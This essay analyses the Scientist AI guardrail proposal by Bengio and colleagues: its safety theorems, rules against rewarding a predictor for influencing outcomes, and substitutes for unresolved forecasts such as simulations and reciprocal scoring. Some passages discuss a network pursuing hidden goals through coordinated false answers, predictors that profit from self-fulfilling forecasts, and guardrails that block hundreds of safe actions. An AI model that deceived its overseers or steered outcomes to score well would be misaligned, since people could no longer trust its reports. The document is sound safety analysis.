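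The argument assumes that Q_t, the network after t steps of training, converges to P_n on those queries. Convergence here means that, for some tolerance δ_t that shrinks to zero, the share of those queries on which Q_t and P_n differ by more than δ_t also shrinks to zero.

Epistemic caution follows because Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2 in every failure. Once δ_t is smaller than ρ/2, all the failures are among the queries where Q and P_n differ by more than δ_t, and the share of those queries goes to zero.

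The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumption. A network that is close to P_n on almost every query can't be far more confident than P_n on many of them. The objective has its minimum at P_n, but training may not find that minimum, and a network of limited size may not be able to represent it. Engineers can't check the assumption directly on real queries because they can't compute P_n, but they could test it in small invented worlds where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

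Bengio and colleagues also warn that a network with finite training may still give overconfident answers to rare queries, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested before. If the system answers a million queries a day and fails on 1 in 100,000, it gives ten overconfident answers a day. These may do little damage if they are scattered among sports results and cooking times, but if all ten concern untried chemical reactions, the guardrail will fail in the cases where people need it most. The engineer's good average hid the danger of novel changes in the same way. Users who want dangerous answers may also search for such failures, and the paper's guarantees don't cover these deliberate attacks.

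A safety margin can protect against small errors in Q, but not against errors in P_n itself. If Q is within two percentage points of P_n, a system that has to block every risk above 10% can start blocking at 8%.

### The safety theorem

A network could give accurate answers at the end of training and still pass through a dangerous stage on the way, or it could stop short of P_n in a dangerous place. The safety theorem addresses this possibility. It counts a network as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem then states that, at every step of training,

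probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised networks can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, and C is a limit on how much training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

The theorem doesn't prove that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of networks would make any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

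Bengio and colleagues present that number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a shared cause of errors could change the number greatly. If one network in 100 wrongly believes that a certain style of conversation is harmless, and therefore misjudges all 10,000 messages, the share of dangerous networks is about one in 100. They accept that dangerous networks could be much more common if the training loss hardly penalised the relevant errors.

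They argue that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous networks only by accident. They suggest testing the claim about R by collecting many networks with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but it could still be false if the search found none.

A more basic limit is that P_n itself supplies the probabilities that decide whether a network counts as dangerous. In the earlier committee example, a network that copied P_n perfectly would let the dangerous action proceed, and comparing the network with P_n wouldn't reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe whether P_n captures the relevant hazards as "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

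They also have to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the network matched P_n exactly. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If 1,000 answers each raised the log odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000. A real system would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

*AI Safety* recommends supplementing the predictor P_n with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. These could catch a hazard that P_n misses, though they would help much less if they relied on the same data and assumptions.

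### Using outcomes without rewarding influence

Developers can use outcomes to look for errors in P_n without breaking the ban on steering. The ban forbids them from rewarding a network for the consequences of its own answers, so the important question is whether those answers could have affected the outcome.

| Use of outcomes | Could the network's answers have affected them? | Compatible with the ban? |
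|---|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts of past events kept out of training | No | Yes |
| Auditing sealed forecasts after the events | No | Yes |
| Adding events that followed released answers to the data for a new run | Yes | Yes, as ordinary observations |
| Choosing the version whose released answers came true most often | Yes | No |

The simplest option is to test the predictor on past events. Developers could train a network on records up to the end of 2024 and score its forecasts of 2025, taking care to avoid the leaks that affect other backtests. They could then train a final network on all the records. The design permits this kind of check because developers may use measurements from a fixed dataset to choose between saved versions, and the scaffold's permitted criteria include calibration.

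Adding a calibration penalty to the training objective is riskier. In the barometer example, where P_n was 50% and the real chance of rain was 30%, a penalty based on the town's own weather would pull Q towards 30%. The forecasts would improve, but P_n would no longer minimise the objective, so the accuracy argument would no longer apply as written. The remedy within the design is to add the town's weather records to the dataset and retrain, which moves P_n itself towards 30%.

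For future events, an auditor could seal the forecasts until the questions resolve, so that a forecast can't cause a bank run by being read. To test what happens when people do read the forecasts, the auditor could release a random half and seal the rest. Suppose there are 500 forecasts of 90%, all made on the assumption that people will read them, and the events happen 90% of the time when the forecasts are released but only 60% of the time when they stay sealed. The released forecasts would pass an ordinary calibration test even though they caused many of the events.

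Audits can also bring back the incentive to steer outcomes that the training removed. Suppose a company deploys ten versions of a predictor and keeps the one with the best public record. A version that causes bank runs by announcing a 95% chance of them will tend to beat one that announces 50%. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between versions by their error after deployment. But even if every training run follows the rules, the same selection could happen over several years if a company keeps adopting the design with the best record. Auditors can safely use any outcome to look for faults and decide what data to collect. To rank versions, they should use only events that none of the versions could have influenced.

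Heitzig suggests a way to learn from released forecasts as well. One network predicts what would happen after each possible report, and a separate search chooses which report to release. Developers score the network's prediction for the released report against the outcome, but don't let the score influence the search's choice. Training then doesn't reward the network for making the event more predictable.

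This still leaves most of the predictions untested. If the system answers 50% and the bank survives, nobody learns what would have happened if it had answered 95%. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose training with such "what if you answered q?" questions, but acknowledge that evaluating the answers accurately is an open problem. This directly affects safety, because the scaffold relies on those answers to choose the less harmful forecast.

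### Objections to the design

Some earlier proposals avoided self-fulfilling forecasts by having the predictor forecast what would happen if nobody learned its answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, since people ask in order to learn the answer. The 2026 design largely avoids this objection by having the predictor forecast what would happen after a particular answer was released, but it relies on the predictions that are hardest to test.

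A second worry is that a network might develop hidden goals that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network pursuing such a goal would have to give many coordinated false answers while keeping its explanations consistent, and that the training objective penalises such errors. They admit that the network might never put some of its internal knowledge into words, so this only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model knows.

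*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even honest answers could be dangerous. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best plan might include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to withhold such a plan if it predicts enough harm, so this case depends on whether P_n predicts the harm correctly. LawZero also accepts that the predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees do not cover deliberate misuse by people.

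The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting in the world. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it. A passive record of who takes it can't show which is true without further assumptions. This is a strong objection to a system that learns only from such records, but the Scientist AI dataset can include experiments that people have carried out. One commenter adds that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes usually come before their effects. The post's author replies that this assumption won't solve much, and that a system limited to knowledge humans have written down would be an index of that knowledge, not a scientist.

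The critic expects such a system to fall behind competitors that can explore freely. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold, or people working with it, can search databases, run simulations and gather new evidence, while the predictor stays out of the loop of action and reward. This would recover much of the lost ability. But a scaffold that chooses its own experiments is itself an agent, and the safety theorem covers only the predictor inside it.

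## What can be checked when a hypothesis will not resolve in time?

The Scientist AI scaffold has to compare what would happen after each of several possible answers, but only one of those outcomes will happen. Other hypotheses resolve decades too late to inform decisions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the risk of human extinction as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing outcome, and each relies on an assumption that the outcome would have tested.

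### Early indicators

An early indicator is an event that resolves soon and should change the probability of a distant hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a disaster by 2100 and a 20% chance that a warning sign will appear by 2030. The forecaster plans to raise the 5% to 13% if the sign appears and lower it to 3% if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%.

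In 2030 a tester can score the 20% forecast for the sign, but not the 13% and 3% forecasts for the disaster with and without it. Another forecaster might also give the sign a 20% chance but consider it irrelevant and stay at 5% for the disaster either way, and would get the same score. Anyone who uses the sign as an indicator has to assume that the first forecaster is right about how it relates to the disaster.

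Stating the link in advance still helps, because people then can't dismiss an awkward result as irrelevant after seeing it. In August 2025, Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about its randomised trial of whether language models help novices do molecular biology laboratory work. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Active Site wanted the respondents to predict the trial's results and record how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk.

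An indicator can help settle a dispute only if the two sides give it different probabilities. If one side gives a warning sign a 60% chance and the other gives it 20%, its appearance favours the first side by a factor of three. *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a way to find informative questions by asking experts to build trees of conditional questions, and applies it to the risks of AI.

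### Conditional forecasts and causes

The 13% and 3% are conditional forecasts, or probabilities of one event if another happens. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the task. Alexander gives no figures for the gap. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions in November 2026. The institute is preparing a new test.

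Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would cause. Suppose a severe epidemic and a mild one are equally likely. Without a mask mandate, the severe one would kill 300,000 people and the mild one 100,000. A mandate would reduce those tolls to 250,000 and 80,000, and the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe epidemics but only 20% of mild ones. The expected toll is 216,000 if there is a mandate and 140,000 if there isn't, even though a mandate saves lives in both severe and mild epidemics.

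Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, avoid this confusion by asking forecasters to assume that the government acts immediately and everything else stays the same. Alexander describes another approach: forecast every combination of the relevant conditions, then vary only the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. This approach could still miss a common cause that nobody included among the conditions.

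### Worlds that can run again

Researchers can see what follows from each option in a decision if it is made in a simulation. In 2017 IARPA, which had funded the Good Judgment tournament, proposed scoring forecasts about alternative histories by rerunning games of *Civilization*. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind for language models.

Testers run a game or an epidemic model up to a chosen moment, save it and write a report on the state of that world. A language model reads the report and makes its forecasts. A program then restarts the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 20 of those runs, its probability was about 2%, and testers can compare the forecast with that probability instead of with a single outcome. The runs estimate P*, in the notation used earlier, but only for the simulated world.

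The method can supply as many rare events as a tester wants. In Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game *SimCity*, Lee and colleagues asked 24 models 940 questions about events that happened in at most 5% of the runs. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimation. Each run starts from the complete saved state, but the models are given only a report. Suppose the same report could describe a city with a 1% chance of a plane crash or one with a 19% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, the best forecast for both is 10%. But a test limited to probabilities below 5% would include only the safer city, so that forecast would look ten times too high. More capable models overestimated less, so at least some of the error was probably avoidable.

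The test of conditional forecasts used Freeciv, an open-source game similar to *Civilization*, with five computer-controlled civilizations competing. Each model made a forecast, was given a true fact about what happened later in the game, and then forecast again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that, on average, updating didn't improve their forecasts.

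No model beat a simple rule that used the event's frequency in other games and ignored the new fact. The rule's mean squared distance from the true probability was 0.064, compared with 0.119 for the average model. Someone who knew the true starting probability and never updated it would have scored 0.015. The models' errors therefore seem to come mainly from their estimates of the starting probability. Lee and colleagues ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

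A simulation can also test causal forecasts. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe an earlier version that edited saved Freeciv games by changing a civilization's government or adding 500 gold to its treasury. The newer version includes an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people, some of whom receive a vaccine on day 21. With the vaccine, all 23 models tested beat a forecast that ignored it. Without a vaccine, only seven of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations. The equations used only the report given to the models, so missing information doesn't explain why the other 17 failed to beat them.

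All of this assumes that skill or error in a simulation carries over to the real world, and there is some evidence that it does. In Freeciv, quantities 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time. For a calibrated forecaster, that would happen at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested models on measles records from US states between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the actual number exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, report that on series with accelerating growth and a risk of sudden change, more capable models made worse forecasts of the range of outcomes.

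The model rankings correlate strongly with two tests on real questions (0.90 and 0.86) but only weakly with ForecastBench (0.37). After an adjustment for general ability, none of the correlations is clearly different from zero. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, warns that good results do not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Simulation-based calibration has the same limit, because a simulator with the wrong rules rewards forecasts that fit those rules.

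### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other could encourage careful work. Suppose three people win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and expects careful modelling to produce the same answer for anyone, the other two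 can win only by doing it too.

With larger teams, your best guess at the other team's median is your own best guess at the truth, unless you expect the other team to lean in a particular direction. Karger and colleagues argue that even an obscure article is worth taking into account, because someone on the other team will probably have read it too. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it.

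An experiment tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that resolved within a month, such as oil prices and Covid cases. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to win prizes for accuracy, for closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or by lottery. The median standardised errors were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group (lower is better), so predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the outcome. On a second measure, which used five percentiles of each forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal scoring group (−0.61 against −0.51). The experiment is good evidence that people make an effort under reciprocal scoring, but it doesn't show what happens when the panel is wrong.

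In August 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters used the method to estimate how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' combined median for US Covid deaths that year was 280,000, and the toll was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The 2020 toll was close to their 75th percentile, so that miss alone doesn't show that they forecast badly, but no one could have told from the teams' agreement that either forecast was too low.

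### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters take turns. Each one sees all the earlier forecasts and adds a new one, and after every turn the market has a small chance of ending. If the previous forecast was q₀, yours is q and the last one is r, you receive

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

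If you raise a forecast from 50% to 70%, you gain 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and lose 0.17 if it ends at 40%.

You have an incentive to report your true probability because the last forecaster will know everything you know and more. If you expected them to end up above your own probability, you should already have raised it. But two people who agree on an extreme forecast earn more than two who agree on a moderate one, so you could be tempted to exaggerate to pull the last forecaster towards an extreme. The market therefore pays the last k forecasters a flat fee and scores everyone else against a person at least k turns later. Each later forecaster brings new evidence, and the upper limit on your influence shrinks geometrically as k grows.

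Srinivasan and colleagues proved that with a large enough k, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational and start from the same prior, and that their pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the truth is fixed. A market in which everyone repeats the same number is also stable, although it pays nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues consider experiments with real people the most important next step.

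The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* casts doubt on a cruder version, in which an ordinary market pays out at its own final price, calling such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final price because the replications took too long. The traders had expected real outcomes to settle it, so their success is no evidence that self-resolving markets work.

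### How a shared mistake survives

Suppose engineers have to judge whether a new reactor would explode within 50 years. They start with a probability of 50%. Five of them each test its cooling on a small rig, and every test succeeds. They all believe that a test is twice as likely to succeed if the reactor is safe, so each success halves the odds of an explosion. After five tests the odds are 1 to 32, a probability of about 3%. In fact, the rig is too small to reproduce the explosion and any reactor would pass, so the probability should still be 50%.

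Under reciprocal scoring, two teams that use such rigs will both have a median forecast of 3%. An engineer who notices the flaw and reports 50% will be 47 points away from the other team's median and lose most of the prize.

In the self-resolving market, the first engineer lowers the forecast from 50% to 33% and gains 0.27 when the market ends at 3%. Suppose that after two tests, the engineer who has noticed the flaw raises the forecast from 20% back to 50%. If the others ignore this and the market still ends at 3%, that engineer loses 0.43. Everyone has reported honestly, as the theorem predicts, yet the only person who was right has lost for making the correction. Both methods would reward the correction if the engineer could explain the flaw and convince the others, but the payments alone do not reveal the flaw.

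### Checking the reasons

Someone who read the engineers' reasoning could find the flaw without waiting 50 years. The 3% depends on the small rig behaving like a full-size reactor, and a full-size trial could test that now. If a dangerous reactor failed such a trial nine times out of ten and a safe one never did, a single success would lower the original 50% to 9%, and a failure would show that the reactor is dangerous.

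In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the quality of a model's reasoning separately from that of its forecast. They gave language models 120 resolved questions, from a collection of 345, and only evidence from before a chosen past date. The models gave answers with probabilities and, in some versions of the test, cited sources and drew a graph of events that might cause the outcome. After each question had resolved, an AI system built a reference graph of the events that mattered. The researchers then measured what share of a model's sources appeared in the reference evidence, and how many of the five most important events its graph contained.

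| Setting | Measure | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | Relevant sources | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | Relevant sources | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and graph | Key events found | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Graph without search | Key events found | 5.1% | 4.7% |

Good reasons were only a weak sign of a correct answer. With search alone, the sources behind wrong answers were almost as relevant as those behind correct ones. Drawing a graph helped models find more key events but lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%. Chi and colleagues think the models have trouble turning relevant evidence into a probability.

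The references also contain errors. Human reviewers accepted 68% of a sample of 492 events and rejected 23% as invented, misdated or unsupported by the cited source. More fundamentally, nobody can build such a reference until the question has resolved. Before then, a reviewer can check whether the sources exist and support the claims, and whether the argument is coherent, but still has to assume that sound premises led to a sound forecast. For example, the FABench models cited real forecasts of *Moana*'s opening weekend, all of which were too high.

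### Acting on the worst theory that still fits

If no check is good enough, a system can prepare for its average forecast being wrong. Suppose again that only one of ten equally plausible theories puts a risk at 60%, so averaging hides the danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al.) proposes using the highest risk that any plausible theory gives, here 60%.

One way to decide which theories are plausible is to rank them by posterior probability and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory provably has at most a δ chance of ever dropping off the list. As long as it stays on, the highest risk given by any theory on the list is at least as high as the real risk. This guarantee requires that the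 true theory had a nonzero prior probability and that the posteriors can be computed.

The guarantee can require a very long list. Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game with 1,024 equally likely theories, where an agent collected rewards but "died" if a reward exceeded a limit. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the system rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, it often died. At values in between, the method performed about as well as averaging.

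A larger example shows how many false alarms can result. Suppose a plant considers 1,000 actions, of which ten have a 60% risk of an accident and 990 have none. There are ten equally plausible theories, one of which is correct. Each of the other nine assigns a 60% risk to a random 5% of the actions and no risk to the rest. The plant blocks any action with an estimated risk above 10%.

| Rule | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
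|---|---|---|
| Average of ten theories | 6 | 71 |
| Worst of ten theories | 0 | 366 |
| Worst of 100 theories | 0 | 984 |

Using the most pessimistic of the ten theories prevents about four accidents that averaging would allow, but it also blocks 295 more safe actions, or 78 false alarms for each accident prevented. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an accident would destroy the plant, but not if it would only break a window. With 99 wrong theories instead of nine, the plant would have to stop almost all work. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an unsolved problem.

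When the theories disagree, the system could instead abstain and refer the action to a person. With ten theories, that would mean 376 referrals, and the reviewers would need some other way to tell the ten dangerous actions from the rest. Abstaining can also make a forecaster's record look better than it should. The engineer who gave every change a 2% risk could have declined to forecast the 50 novel ones and avoided every bad miss. A calibration result should therefore include the share of questions the forecaster declined.

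### Which substitutes stay closest to the world?

The table ranks the methods by how much contact with the real world they keep, starting with the most.

| Method | Contact with the real world | Assumption in place of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early indicators | Events that resolve soon | The indicator has the expected link to the hypothesis |
| Checks on reasoning | Sources and premises that people can test now | Sound premises led to a sound forecast |
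| Simulated worlds | Comparisons with real records, such as the measles data | Skill and errors carry over from the simulation |
| Worst plausible theory | Data that have already made other theories implausible | The true theory is still on the list |
| Reciprocal scoring | The forecasters' records on other questions | The teams don't share a bias |
| Self-resolving markets | Whatever the traders already know | The traders' shared prior and evidence are sound |

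The order of neighbouring rows is debatable, and a method with less contact may be more useful for some purposes. For example, a simulation can show a model's habits across thousands of forecasts, while an early indicator may give one result in five years. The two methods at the bottom collect what people already know well, but they add new evidence only if a participant brings it. Engineers who rely on these methods could spend part of the prize money on the full-size trial.
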